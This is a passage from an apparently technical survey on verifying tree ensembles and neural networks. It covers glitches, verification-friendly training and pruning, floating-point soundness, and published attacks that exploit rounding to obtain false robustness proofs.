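Some features have no natural direction, so requiring monotonicity would be wrong, but a score that drops and recovers within a narrow range still looks suspicious. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, call this a glitch. It consists of three inputs $x^-$, $x$ and $x^+$ that differ only in one feature $i$, in increasing order, with a score in the middle that is either lower than both others or higher than both. Its magnitude is

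$$\frac{\min\{|f(x) - f(x^-)|,\ |f(x) - f(x^+)|\}}{x_i^+ - x_i^-}.$$

The five-leaf loan tree from the first section has a glitch for applicants with a debt of 11. The score is +2 for incomes just below 40, −1 from 40 to below 60, and +3 from 60. The smaller of the two jumps is 3 and the distance between them is about 20, so the magnitude is about 0.15. If only incomes from 40 to 41 were refused, the magnitude would be about 3. Like a robustness radius, the magnitude depends on how the analyst scales the feature. Chandra and colleagues state that a glitch always involves thresholds from two different trees, but this single tree has one.

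In a breast cancer model, Chandra and colleagues found a narrow range in which the predicted likelihood of malignancy falls sharply and then rises again as the cell boundaries become more irregular. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly.

Searching for glitches is more selective than searching for robustness violations. For each robustness violation near a test example, Chandra and colleagues checked whether the training data contained two nearby records with different classes, which would make a change of class in that area expected. On one diabetes model, there were such records for 389 of 392 violations, while the search for glitches found 23. On a model with less dense data, there were such records for only 35 of 258 violations. Some glitches also match real patterns in the data, so a person still has to review each one.

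Finding glitches is NP-complete, even for trees of depth 4, and the encoding needs three copies of the variables. With a MILP solver, Chandra and colleagues' tool could usually decide within the 5,000-second limit whether a given feature had a glitch above a minimum magnitude. With Z3, which was very quick on the earthquake rules, every query timed out on 10 of the 15 models. Even with the MILP solver, the search for the largest glitch timed out on five models, although it still returned the largest it had found.

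A model that is monotone in a feature can't have a glitch in that feature, so monotone constraints prevent glitches where the direction of the feature's effect is known. Chandra and colleagues leave open how to train a model without glitches in other features. They suspect that most glitches come from gaps in the training data but haven't tested this.

### The same questions for neural networks

Researchers have also built global verifiers for networks. Fairify, a 2023 tool by Sumon Biswas and Hridesh Rajan, checks individual fairness with an SMT solver. According to Naik and colleagues, it shrinks the problem by removing neurons that stay inactive. In 2024, Anagha Athavale, Ezio Bartocci and colleagues extended a local robustness verifier to global robustness and fairness. They used versions of these properties that apply only to confident predictions. FairQuant, from 2025, computes the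 percentage of inputs for which a network is provably fair or unfair. It stops after a set number of rounds and reports the remaining inputs as undecided.

FairQuant's percentages refer to inputs, so they are easier to interpret than XCount's cells. XCount estimates the full count and leaves no share undecided, but its guarantee holds only with high probability.

Two-input queries are harder for networks than for tree ensembles in one respect. In a tree ensemble, a leaf whose path never tests sex is the same for both applicants, and SViM gets much of its speed from this. In an ordinary network, every input feeds every neuron in the first hidden layer, so a change in sex can alter all of them and everything after them. A verifier also cannot prove that a network is monotone by checking its parts separately and adding up the results, because each layer transforms the output of the one before.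 A developer can still make a network monotone by design, for instance by allowing only non-negative weights, and then needs no search to verify that property.

Confidence causes a difficulty that may look specific to networks but isn't. With several classes, a model usually converts its scores into probabilities with the softmax function,

$$p_c = \frac{e^{f_c}}{\sum_k e^{f_k}},$$

which is not linear. Athavale and colleagues therefore approximate it with linear bounds. Varshney and colleagues avoid the problem for trees by defining confidence as a ratio. If the winning class $c$ must be at least $g$ times as likely as any other class $k$, the denominators cancel, and the condition becomes

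$$f_c(x) \ge f_k(x) + \ln g.$$

This is linear in the scores, and it would work equally well for a network.

Kumar expects networks to be harder to verify than trees but doesn't measure the difference. The experiments on sensitivity and glitches also cover only tree ensembles. Trees have a structural advantage on global properties, but no one has measured how much time it saves when the models are equally accurate.

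## Training and pruning models so that they can be verified

The verifiers described so far take a trained model as given. A developer can also prepare a model for verification by restricting its training or by pruning it afterwards. The aim can be a robust model, a small model, or a model whose robustness is quick to check.

Achieving one of these doesn't guarantee the others. A single decision tree with 10,000 leaves is quick to verify because the verifier only has to measure the distance to each leaf, but the tree is large and may be fragile. The trees that encode 3-SAT have four leaves each, yet ensembles of them are as hard to verify as any. The robust forests in the fraud experiment took roughly ten times as long to verify as ordinary boosted trees.

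### Keeping thresholds apart

Ensembles are hard to verify because a change that makes one tree go wrong may stop another from going wrong. Calzavara and colleagues therefore train ensembles in which the trees can't interact in this way, an approach they call verifiable learning. Let $k$ be the largest change that an attacker can make to a feature. An ensemble is large-spread if, whenever two different trees test the same feature, their thresholds $v$ and $v'$ satisfy

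$$|v - v'| > 2k.$$

Suppose $k = 0.05$, so that thresholds must be more than 0.10 apart. One tree contributes −1 if a feature is below 0.30 and +1 otherwise. A second tree contributes +1 if the same feature is below 0.38 and −1 otherwise. These thresholds are too close, at only 0.08 apart. An input with the value 0.34 can move anywhere from 0.29 to 0.39, so it can cross either threshold. Each tree's worst case is −1, but the sum can't reach −2, because no value is both below 0.30 and at least 0.38. The true minimum is 0, and a verifier has to analyze both trees together to find it.

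If the second threshold moves to 0.41, the gap becomes 0.11. Only values from 0.25 to 0.35 can then cross the first threshold, and only values from 0.36 to 0.46 can cross the second. Perturbing the input at 0.34 can still change the first tree's output to −1, but the second tree's output stays at +1. The two worst cases add up to 0, which is now the true minimum.

The same holds for every feature. Its permitted interval is $2k$ wide, so it can contain thresholds from at most one tree. Successful attacks on different trees must therefore change different features, and an attacker can combine them without conflict. (Thresholds within one tree can be as close as the training algorithm likes, since the verifier examines all of that tree's leaves anyway.)

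In the graph of overlapping boxes, this means that every leaf the input can reach in one tree overlaps every leaf it can reach in any other. Adding up each tree's best reachable leaf usually gives a bound that is too high, but here the bound is exact under the L-infinity norm. MERGE would compute this exact bound before merging any trees, and Veritas before extending its first state.

### Votes, scores and norms

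The 2023 work covers forests in which each tree votes for one of two classes. For each tree, the verifier finds the smallest change that makes it vote for the wrong class. It then sorts these changes by size and combines just enough of the smallest ones to give the wrong class a majority. With $N$ nodes and $m$ trees, this takes time proportional to $N + m \log m$.

For example, suppose all five trees in a forest vote to approve an applicant, and the limit on the change is $k = 0.05$. Three of the trees would switch after changes of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 to different features, and no change within the limit would switch the other two. Under L-infinity, the combined change has size 0.04, so the decision can flip. Under L1 the sizes add up to 0.09, and under L2 they combine to about 0.054. Both exceed the limit, so the forest is robust under those norms. The method is exact in all three cases.

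Boosted trees output scores instead of votes, which makes attacks harder to compare. A small change to the input may lower one tree's score slightly, while a larger change lowers another's a lot. Under L-infinity this doesn't matter, because an attacker can make all the changes at once. Calzavara and colleagues showed in 2024 that the verifier only has to pick the most harmful reachable leaf in each tree, in time proportional to the number of nodes. Under L1 or L2 the changes share one budget, so choosing among them is a knapsack problem, and verification is NP-hard even for large-spread ensembles.

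Their algorithm for these norms fills in a table with one row per tree and one column for each whole-number budget from zero to the attacker's limit. Each entry holds the largest drop in score that an attacker can achieve across the trees processed so far with that budget. Under L0, the table needs only four columns if the attacker can change three features. Under L1, the algorithm must first convert distances to whole numbers, and high precision makes the table very wide. Rounding the distances down and the budget up can save time, and although this may produce false alarms, it never misses an attack.

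L0 also restricts the model much more tightly. An attacker who changes a feature can set it to any value, so no gap between thresholds is wide enough, and no two trees in the ensemble can share a feature.

### How training enforces the gaps

Large-spread ensembles are hard to obtain by selecting trees from an ordinary forest. In Calzavara and colleagues' experiments, any two trees violated the large-spread condition, because important features appear in many trees, often with the same thresholds. Finding a large-spread subset of a given size is also NP-hard.

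Their 2023 algorithm therefore moves thresholds as well. It trains up to six times as many trees as it needs and starts with a random one. It then repeatedly adds the tree that violates the condition on the fewest features and pushes the offending thresholds apart by random amounts. Thresholds of 0.30 and 0.38 might become 0.25 and 0.43. If it can't remove all violations within a set number of rounds, it discards the tree. For larger forests, it can divide the features into groups and build a separate set of trees on each, since trees without common features can't violate the condition.

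The boosting version is simpler. It modifies LightGBM, a popular library for boosted trees, to keep a list of the thresholds already in use. If $k = 0.05$ and one tree splits a feature at 0.30, no later tree can split that feature from 0.20 to 0.40. Training may have to stop early if too few splits remain.

Either way, $k$ has to be chosen before training. A bank that later wants proofs for larger changes may have to train a new model. The condition also limits how many trees can use a feature. On a feature that runs from 0 to 1, at most ten thresholds fit more than 0.10 apart, so at most ten trees can test it when $k = 0.05$. With 20 such features, each tree in an ensemble of 100 could use only two features on average. Under the boosting method, only one tree can use a yes-or-no feature, because the feature has only one useful split.

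### What the restriction costs and gains

Calzavara and colleagues tested both versions on two-class problems with 784 features (images of clothing and digits), 630 features (malware) and 254 features (web spam). The table shows results, in per cent, for the largest L-infinity change they tried on each dataset. The forests have 101 trees with a maximum depth of 6. A range means that Silva, the verifier for the ordinary ensembles, ran out of time on some examples.

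| Ensemble and data | $k$ | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Verified accuracy, ordinary | Verified accuracy, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, clothing | 0.015 | 96 | 92 | 50–52 | 89 |
| Forest, digits | 0.015 | 99 | 99 | 62–72 | 94 |
| Forest, malware | 0.015 | 98 | 88 | 78 | 88 |
| Forest, spam | 0.0006 | 94 | 85 | 81 | 82 |
| Boosted, clothing | 0.015 | 97 | 97 | 47–89 | 88 |
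| Boosted, digits | 0.03 | 99 | 99 | 75–95 | 97 |
| Boosted, spam | 0.0008 | 99 | 99 | 61–97 | 96 |

How much accuracy a forest loses depends heavily on the data. The digit forest became much more robust with no visible loss of accuracy, while the spam forest lost nine points of accuracy and gained one point of verified accuracy. Calzavara and colleagues found that the large-spread spam and malware forests relied more than the ordinary ones on features with widely scattered values. These features are harder to push across a threshold but don't always predict as well.

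The boosted models lost no accuracy at this level of rounding. Calzavara and colleagues suggest this is because boosting trains each tree to compensate for the weaknesses of earlier ones. The forest algorithm also moves thresholds after training without changing the votes at the leaves, whereas the boosting algorithm picks the best split among those still allowed. Under L0 and L1, the boosted spam models lost two to three points of accuracy.

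It is less clear that the boosted models became more robust. On clothing and spam, the large-spread result lies within the range for the ordinary model, so the ordinary model could be just as robust. Under L1, the large-spread clothing model was less robust than the ordinary one at the largest change, with a verified accuracy of 66% compared with 72%. Large-spread training makes robustness quick to check, and any improvement in robustness is a side effect.

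The gains in speed are much larger. Calzavara and colleagues' verifier CARVE checked the large-spread digit forest on the whole test set in 129 seconds, using 0.03 GB of memory. Silva took 14,448 seconds on the ordinary forest and could not settle 190 images within a limit of one minute and 64 GB per image. With ten minutes per image, it still could not settle 166.

Calzavara and colleagues compared boosted ensembles of the same size on 500 test examples. At the largest change, Silva took 3,448 seconds for the clothing model and 2,142 for the spam model, while the new verifier took 4 seconds for each large-spread counterpart. On digits, Silva took 1 to 4 seconds and was at least as fast as the new verifier. They couldn't explain why the ordinary digit model was so easy to verify.

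These experiments change both the model and the verifier, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from each. They also don't include Veritas. Veritas's first bound would already be exact on a large-spread ensemble under L-infinity, so it should be fast there too, and most of the gain there probably comes from the model.

Training takes longer in return, but only once. Forests of up to 75 trees took at most 145 seconds to train. The slowest was the spam forest with 101 trees and the largest change, which took about half an hour.

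### Making ensembles smaller with LOP

A developer who doesn't want to fix $k$ in advance can make the ensemble smaller instead. *Compressing tree ensembles through Level-wise Optimization and Pruning* (Devos, Martens and colleagues, 2025) presents LOP, a method that removes whole trees and parts of trees, then adjusts the remaining leaf values to compensate. It may lose less than 0.5 percentage points of performance on validation data (examples held back from training).

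The KU Leuven group explained the procedure in what appears to be an earlier version of the method, by Devos, Oruç and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Ensemble Compression for Interpretability*. The program works down from the roots, one level at a time. Let $f_n(x)$ be the value that the subtree below node $n$ gives to input $x$. For all nodes at the current level, in all trees together, the program fits a coefficient $c_n$ and a constant $b_n$ and replaces the subtree's output with

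$$c_n f_n(x) + b_n.$$

If $c_n$ is zero, the output no longer depends on anything below the node, so a single leaf with the value $b_n$ can replace the subtree. A coefficient of zero at the root removes the entire tree.

The program fits these numbers by logistic regression with L1 regularisation, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values $|c_n|$. This penalty rises at the same rate however close a coefficient is to zero, so many coefficients end up at exactly zero. A penalty on the squares would mostly leave coefficients small but nonzero, so nothing could be removed.

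Suppose one subtree splits applicants by debt and gives them either 0.5 or 0.7. Setting $c_n = 0$ and $b_n = 0.6$ removes the split and changes each applicant's score by 0.1. This change alone might make some predictions worse. But unlike methods that prune each tree separately, the program fits the coefficients of the other trees at the same time, so the other trees can make up for part of the difference.

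Devos and colleagues compared LOP with four other methods on XGBoost models for 14 two-class datasets. Their summary figures are:

| Method | What it removes | Compression ratio | Performance lost, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global refinement | leaves with similar values | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| Individual contributions | whole trees | 5.1 | 0.4 |
| LRL1 | whole trees | 1.5 | 0 |
| ForestPrune | trees and subtrees at a chosen level | 33.4 | 0.4 |
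| LOP | trees and subtrees, level by level | 50 | 0.6 |

According to the paper's abstract, LOP often compresses 10 to 100 times better than competing methods. The summary figures support this for the two methods that remove only whole trees, but LOP's compression ratio is only about six times that of global refinement and 1.5 times that of ForestPrune. ForestPrune also lost slightly less performance than LOP. LOP's loss of 0.6 points exceeds its limit of 0.5, presumably because the limit applies only to the validation data.

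Devos and colleagues give verification as a reason for compressing ensembles, since verification time often grows exponentially with ensemble size. Their summary results cover size and performance, though, so they don't show how much time LOP saves a verifier. The saving could be large. Compressing 100 trees with 64 leaves each by a factor of 50, to 32 trees with four leaves each, would reduce the number of leaf combinations from about $4 \times 10^{180}$ to about $2 \times 10^{19}$.

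Actual times are unlikely to fall that far, because a good verifier skips most of the combinations. In the original Veritas experiments by Devos and colleagues, larger and deeper ensembles left a wider relative gap between the upper and lower bounds, while the running time stayed fairly constant. Pruning may therefore help a verifier with a time limit complete more proofs rather than finish sooner.

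Shrinking a model can also make it harder to verify quickly. In *Boosted Trees on a Diet*, Herrmann and colleagues train boosted trees for small battery-powered devices and reward the reuse of features and thresholds to save memory. Their models are 4 to 16 times smaller than LightGBM models with the same performance. But when two trees share a threshold on the same feature, the gap between their thresholds is zero, so the model isn't large-spread. Sharing thresholds could still help a MILP solver, which needs only one binary variable for each distinct test. The best way to shrink an ensemble may therefore depend on which verifier will check it.

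### When a proof carries over to the original model

If a bank prunes its loan model and proves that the small version is robust but keeps using the large one, the proof doesn't necessarily apply to the large model, even if the two agree on nearly all past applicants.

Suppose the original model has two trees. The first contributes −1 for incomes below 40 and +1 for incomes of 40 or more. The second contributes −1.5 for incomes from 49 to below 50 and 0 otherwise. If one validation applicant in 500 has an income in that range, removing the second tree changes at most 0.2% of decisions, well within LOP's limit.

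Both models approve the loan for an applicant with an income of 47. The pruned model gives a score of +1 for every income from 42 to 52, so a verifier can prove that a change of up to 5 won't affect its decision. But the original model refuses the same applicant at an income of 49.5, with a score of −0.5, so this guarantee does not hold for the original. Pruning on validation data tends to remove rarely used parts of a model, which are where a verifier might find a counterexample.

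The simplest solution is to deploy the pruned model. The proof then applies to the model that makes the decisions, and the bank only needs to check that the new model is accurate enough. Equivalence between the two models matters when the bank can't replace the original, for instance because a regulator has already approved it.

In *Free Lunch in the Forest*, Emine, Forel and colleagues prune boosted ensembles without changing their predictions for any possible input. The program first looks for a smaller ensemble that agrees with the original on a finite set of points. It then searches the whole input space for a point where the two disagree. If it finds one, it adds the point to the set and prunes again. When no such point exists, the two models are equivalent.

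The last search is itself a verification problem. When one of the models always answers "no", the task is to determine whether the other ever gives a positive output, a problem that Kantchelian and colleagues proved NP-complete. This kind of pruning therefore still requires a hard computation, but the bank does it only once and can then run many queries on the smaller model.

Even an equivalence proof covers only the outputs it compares. Two ensembles can predict the same class for every input but give different scores. A proof that one of them is robust, or that it follows a rule such as "refuse everyone with more than ten late payments", then also holds for the other, because these properties depend only on the predicted class. A proof that the score never falls as income rises may not hold for the other, because it depends on the scores themselves.

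Requiring agreement everywhere also limits how many trees the program can remove. *PINE* (2026) keeps predictions the same only for realistic inputs, which allows more pruning. The "conformal" in its full title refers to a statistical method that uses held-out data to set a cutoff within which a chosen share of new data from the same source should fall.

For verification, it matters which inputs count as realistic, because a robustness proof for the pruned model carries over to the original model only if every input in the norm ball lies in the region where their predictions are guaranteed to agree. A ball around an ordinary applicant can easily extend outside that region, for example to a 20-year-old with an unusually long employment history. A proof about the whole domain doesn't carry over without a separate check of the inputs outside that region. *PINE* is better suited to a bank that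 wants a smaller model with familiar behaviour than to one that wants to prove properties of the original model.

### Training networks for verification

Developers can prepare neural networks for verification too. In 2019, Kai Xiao and colleagues trained networks to have sparse weights, meaning that many are zero, and stable ReLUs, which the verifier doesn't have to split into cases. In a network with 300 neurons, making 280 of them stable reduces the number of cases from $2^{300}$ to $2^{20}$, or about a million.

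Stability makes a network less flexible. If every neuron were stable over the whole input domain, the network would be a linear model. Training for stability around each example is less restrictive, because a neuron can still be active for one example and inactive for another.

Certified training adjusts the weights to reduce the verifier's upper bound on the worst error anywhere in a ball around each example, whereas ordinary training reduces the error on the example itself. The program has to compute this bound at every training step, so it often uses interval arithmetic or a similarly fast method.

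The earlier example of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 0.5x$ for $x$ from −1 to 1, where interval arithmetic gave a lower bound of −0.5 instead of 0, shows why training can help. A network can compute the same function as

$$0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

Each term now lies between 0 and 0.5, so interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 0, which proves the property at once. Both versions produce the same output for every input, but only this one is easy to verify with interval arithmetic. Certified training favours weights of this kind.

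The upper bound is still loose, however. Interval arithmetic puts the maximum at 1, but the true maximum is 0.5 because the two terms can't both be large for the same input. Certified training would penalise the network for errors that no input can cause, which might reduce its accuracy. A 2023 method by Mark Niklas Müller and colleagues tightens the bounds by computing them for smaller boxes inside the ball. The final network then needs a more precise verifier, because training no longer bounds the error over the whole ball.

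Developers can also make verification easier by pruning networks or choosing special types of network. Calzavara and colleagues mention binarised networks, which restrict weights and neuron outputs to two values. The formula networks in the planning experiments became faster to verify for a similar reason.

### Whether this favours trees

Training or pruning models for verification increases the advantage of trees over neural networks in exact verification of local robustness under L-infinity. Large-spread ensembles can provably be verified in linear time, however many trees they have. Calzavara and colleagues point out that the methods for neural networks make verification faster in practice but offer no such guarantee. A network with mostly stable neurons can still have enough unstable ones to make exact verification infeasible.

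However, a bank needs a sound proof for as many applicants as possible and rarely needs the exact answer. A network trained with interval bounds can provide many of these proofs in about the time it takes to run the network a few times. If both kinds of model can be checked in seconds, the difference in verification time hardly matters, and the bank should compare how much accuracy each restriction loses on its own data. The experiments on large-spread ensembles don't include networks, and they use images, malware and spam rather than loan records. With only a few dozen features and a larger $k$, the required gaps between thresholds could reduce accuracy much more than they did in those experiments.

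Large-spread training also doesn't help with properties that cover the whole domain. The gaps separate the trees only because each feature can move by at most $k$. If income can take any value, it can cross every income threshold, and the trees interact again. Calzavara and colleagues leave global robustness to future work. Training constraints offer a similar shortcut for monotonicity, but they are also available for networks.

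The guarantee applies only to tree ensembles trained in a special way. A bank that uses an ordinary XGBoost model would have to replace it to get the guarantee. Since the bank would be training a new model anyway, it could also consider a neural network trained for verification.

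## Whether the proof holds for the program that runs

A proof about a model may not hold for the program that runs it, just as a proof about a pruned ensemble may not hold for the original. Most verifiers treat the model's calculations as exact arithmetic on real numbers. Deployed models use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, so the program often has to round its results.

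### Why the order of addition matters

A 32-bit floating-point number, the usual format in machine learning, keeps 24 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to $2^{24}$, or 16,777,216, but only the even ones from there to $2^{25}$. The number $2^{24} + 1$ lies halfway between two representable numbers, and the standard rule rounds it down to $2^{24}$. In 32-bit arithmetic, therefore,

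$$(2^{24} + 1) - 2^{24} = 0, \qquad (2^{24} - 2^{24}) + 1 = 1.$$

In exact arithmetic both results are 1. The order in which a program adds numbers can depend on the library, the processor and the number of parallel threads, so the same model can give different outputs on different machines.

Each addition has a relative error of at most $u = 2^{-24}$, about $6 \times 10^{-8}$. With 64-bit numbers, which keep 53 binary digits, $u$ is about $10^{-16}$.

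### Comparing a feature with a threshold

Comparing two floating-point numbers involves no rounding, so a tree always takes the correct branch if the input and the threshold have the same format, but it may not if the formats differ. For example, neither 32-bit nor 64-bit numbers can represent 0.1 exactly. The nearest 32-bit number is about 0.1000000015, and the nearest 64-bit number is slightly smaller. Suppose a tree sends values below 0.1 to the left and stores this threshold in 32 bits. A program that compares the threshold with a 64-bit input of 0.1 sends the input left. A program that first converts the input to 32 bits sends it right, because the two numbers are then equal.

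XGBoost converts all data to 32-bit floats, which can change a prediction. In an example from its documentation, a small model splits dates at 20180132, and one training date is 20180131. A 32-bit float can't store this odd number above $2^{24}$ exactly, so XGBoost rounds it up to 20180132 and takes the right branch. A verifier that read the date exactly would take the left branch.

Such collisions are more likely than they sound, because thresholds often coincide with values in the training data, and values such as ages and prices recur. The package tidypredict translates trained models into R formulas or database queries. In its documentation, *Float precision at split boundaries* gives an example where the value in the training data was 6.226 and the threshold is 6.2259998. The translated model puts a new case with the value 6.226 above the threshold, while the original model treats the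 two as equal.

A mismatch like this can produce a false proof. If the region contains all values up to and including 0.1, a verifier that works in 64 bits concludes that every input goes left, but the deployed model sends an input of exactly 0.1 to the right. To prevent this, the verifier can convert the ends of each interval to 32 bits before it starts. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so every input in the original interval, once converted, lies between the converted ends.

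### Adding up the leaves

The sum of the leaf values does involve rounding. If an input reaches leaves with the values $v_1, \dots, v_K$ and the program computes the sum $\hat{s}$, the standard error bound is

$$\Big|\hat{s} - \sum_k v_k\Big| \ \le\ \frac{(K-1)u}{1-(K-1)u}\ \sum_k |v_k|.$$

For 1,000 trees in 32-bit arithmetic, the fraction is about $6 \times 10^{-5}$. If every leaf value is between -0.1 and 0.1, the absolute values add up to at most 100, so the error is at most 0.006. This bound holds whatever order the values are added in.

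A verifier can use this error as a safety margin. To prove that a bank's program refuses everyone in a region, the verifier has to show that the exact score stays below −0.006 instead of below zero. For Veritas, this changes only the threshold for its upper bound. With 64-bit sums, the margin shrinks to about $10^{-11}$.

When the margin is too wide for a proof, a verifier can instead compute the program's actual output for a whole box, provided it has the order of addition. All inputs in a box reach the same leaves, so the program performs the same additions for each of them and makes the same rounding errors.

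Rounding also leaves some monotonicity proofs intact. If every tree in an ensemble is monotone in income, as XGBoost's constraints ensure, a higher income never lowers any of the numbers that the program adds. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so a higher income never lowers the computed score either, provided the program always adds the trees in the same sequence. Other functions can lose monotonicity through rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, $x/(1+|x|)$, which some networks use in place of ReLU. In exact arithmetic it always rises with $x$, but in 32 bits it falls from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994 when $x$ increases from 15 to about 15.000003.

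Someone who controls the leaf values can make the rounding errors in an ensemble very large. Suppose the first of 1,000 trees always contributes 1,000,000, the last always contributes −1,000,000, and each of the others contributes 0.01. The exact score is 9.98. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so each 0.01 disappears when the program adds it, and the computed score is 0. The error bound covers this error because the absolute values add up to more than two million, which makes the margin about 120. With a margin that large, the verifier can't prove anything about a score of 9.98.

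### What tree verifiers assume

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani deal with rounding by making their verifier, VoTE, imitate the deployed program's arithmetic. VoTE uses 32-bit numbers, adds the trees' outputs and then divides by the number of trees, which they say matches the libraries scikit-learn and CatBoost. They warn that other libraries may use 64-bit numbers or divide each tree's output before adding.

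The order in which a program adds and divides the trees' outputs can determine whether a property holds. Suppose each of ten trees gives a class a probability of 1. Adding the probabilities and then dividing by 10 gives exactly 1. Dividing first gives ten values of 0.1, which add up to 1.0000001 in 32-bit arithmetic, so the property that no probability exceeds 1 fails.

It is also unclear how closely VoTE's arithmetic matches CatBoost's today. According to tidypredict's documentation, CatBoost and LightGBM store thresholds in 32 bits but leaf values in 64. CatBoost may have changed since 2019, or the two descriptions may refer to different parts of it. Anyone who relies on the match has to check the installed version.

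The argument for Veritas's upper bound assumes exact leaf values and exact sums. A program that computes this bound with rounded numbers needs a margin for its own errors as well as for those of the deployed model. The margin for its own errors is tiny in 64-bit arithmetic. Veritas also works on a copy of the model, as did its predecessor, treeck. Treeck first converts an XGBoost model into its own tree format, so the proof depends on how that conversion handles thresholds.

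### Attacks on network verifiers

Rounding errors are harder to follow through a neural network, where each layer multiplies and adds numbers that earlier layers have rounded. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) changed one pixel of an image by up to a millionth and saw the outputs fluctuate irregularly. No neuron switched on or off, so in exact arithmetic the output would have been linear over that range. A tree ensemble's output would not have changed unless the pixel crossed a threshold.

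They used these fluctuations to refute a robustness proof from MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer linear programming (MILP). They started with an image that the verifier had proved robust and darkened it until the verifier could only just prove it robust. They then used the verifier to find the image within the permitted distance that was closest to being misclassified, and made tiny random changes to that image until the deployed network misclassified it.

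Jia and Rinard tried this on 32 images from each of two datasets, with five ways of computing the same network in the machine learning library PyTorch. They succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. Half of the 64 attempts against Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, worked, compared with eight of 64 against matrix multiplication on the same GPU. The darkened images lie almost exactly on the edge of what the verifier can prove, so these results don't imply that a quarter of ordinary proofs are wrong.

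It was harder to get a false proof from CROWN, whose bounds are looser. It proved 29 of the 32 original digit images robust but none of the darkened ones. Jia and Rinard therefore built a network for CROWN with a neuron that, in exact arithmetic, comes right up to the point of switching on but stays off throughout the region. CROWN proved this network robust, but rounding errors switched the neuron on in all five implementations.

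Jia and Rinard argue that verifying a slightly larger ball than necessary does not solve the problem, because nothing guarantees that the extra distance is enough, and the network's designer can scale up its outputs until a rounding error of $10^{-7}$ determines the class.

In 2025, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity extended the attack to exploit the environment in which a network runs. They built networks whose behaviour depends on the order or precision of the computation, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. For example, one neuron can compute the sum from the start of this section, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$, and later layers can use the result as a switch. The network classifies normally if the result is 1 and follows the attacker's rules if it is 0.

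Careful rounding inside the verifier doesn't prevent this. Some verifiers use interval arithmetic that rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the interval always contains the exact result. If such a verifier subtracts first, it gets the correct interval for exact arithmetic, from 1 to 1. But a deployed program that adds first outputs 0, which is outside that interval. Szász and his co-authors call a guarantee about exact arithmetic theoretical soundness. Practical soundness requires bounds on what the deployed program can output, and they argue that it takes far more computation to achieve.

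Such constructions pose little danger to a bank that trains its own model, but more to a bank that buys a model and accepts the seller's proof.

### Verifiers that allow for rounding

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) measures how much rounding matters for networks that nobody has tampered with. The method studied computes a single number $L$ for the whole network that limits how fast the gap between two class scores can change as the input changes. If the gap at an image exceeds $L\epsilon$, no change within an L2 distance of $\epsilon$ can alter the class.

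For three ordinarily trained image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only at distances between about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$. At the usual distances of 0.141 to 0.3, a search found none for any certified test image. But when he added a million to the output of every neuron in the digit network's last hidden layer and subtracted its effect in the next layer, the same method as with the two large trees in the 1,000-tree ensemble, 24 of the 9,549 certificates were false. The network's accuracy barely changed, from 98.40% to 98.33%.

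Murray's solution also resembles the margin for trees. His certifier calculates how far rounding could move the outputs for any input in the ball and requires a correspondingly larger gap between the scores. Running the network once in 64 bits before deployment tightens this allowance. He compared the certifier with GPUPoly, an older verifier that also accounts for rounding. The table shows verified accuracy in per cent.

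| Images | Murray, exact arithmetic | Murray, 32-bit | GPUPoly, exact arithmetic | GPUPoly, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 95.40 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 |
| Clothing | 79.54 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 |
| CIFAR-10 objects | 35.95 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 |
| Letters and digits, 47 classes | 71.25 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 |

The tools use different norms, so the table's results are best compared within each tool. GPUPoly's 32-bit results are somewhat too favorable because they come from a modified version that undercounts the rounding errors. When the networks ran in 64 bits, neither tool lost any certificates.

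The loss from 32-bit soundness grows with the size of the network. On tabular data from particle physics, widening the hidden layers from 128 to 1,024 neurons raised the loss in Murray's basic version from 0.4 to 5.9 percentage points. With the 64-bit measurements, the loss was at most 1.4 points.

Most leading verifiers make no such allowance. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT and NNV among those that assume exact arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations. A more direct approach is to verify the network's source code with tools for ordinary software, which model floating-point numbers bit by bit. Manino and colleagues tested eight such tools on 912 small programs, from single activation functions to complete networks. On average, the tools gave the correct verdict for 11% of the programs, gave a wrong one for 3%, and reached no verdict on the rest.

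Trees have an advantage because their only rounding errors come from one sum, whose error is easy to bound, whereas a network passes errors from layer to layer and can amplify them. But a developer who can run a network of moderate size in 64 bits may also lose no proofs to rounding, so the advantage is mainly that the argument for trees is simpler. The tree verifiers also appear to have faced far fewer attempts to break them than MIPVerify or CROWN, so the lack of known failures is weak evidence that they are sound in practice.

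### Errors inside the verifier

Even a proof about exact arithmetic can be wrong if the verifier's own calculations are inexact. MILP solvers usually work with floating-point numbers and accept small constraint violations. By default, Gurobi allows violations of up to $10^{-6}$ and treats a variable as an integer if it is within $10^{-5}$ of one. In the MILP encoding of a tree ensemble, the solver might therefore accept a score of −0.0000005 where the constraint requires at least zero. Running the model on the proposed counterexample exposes this error.

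Another default setting can make a robustness radius too large. Gurobi stops when its best solution is within 0.01% of its lower bound, so it may report a radius of 5 when the true radius is 4.9996. Reporting the lower bound instead avoids this, although rounding can make the bound slightly wrong too. SMT solvers such as Z3 can avoid rounding by calculating with exact fractions. Jia and Rinard observed in 2020 that the SMT-based tools for neural networks used floating-point numbers instead, for speed.

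Ordinary programming errors in the verifier are another risk. Users saw both Reluplex and MIPVerify give occasional wrong answers on large benchmarks, and MIPVerify sometimes returned "not a number" for pruned networks. Proving a verifier correct would remove this risk, but *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls such a proof close to infeasible for a mature tool.

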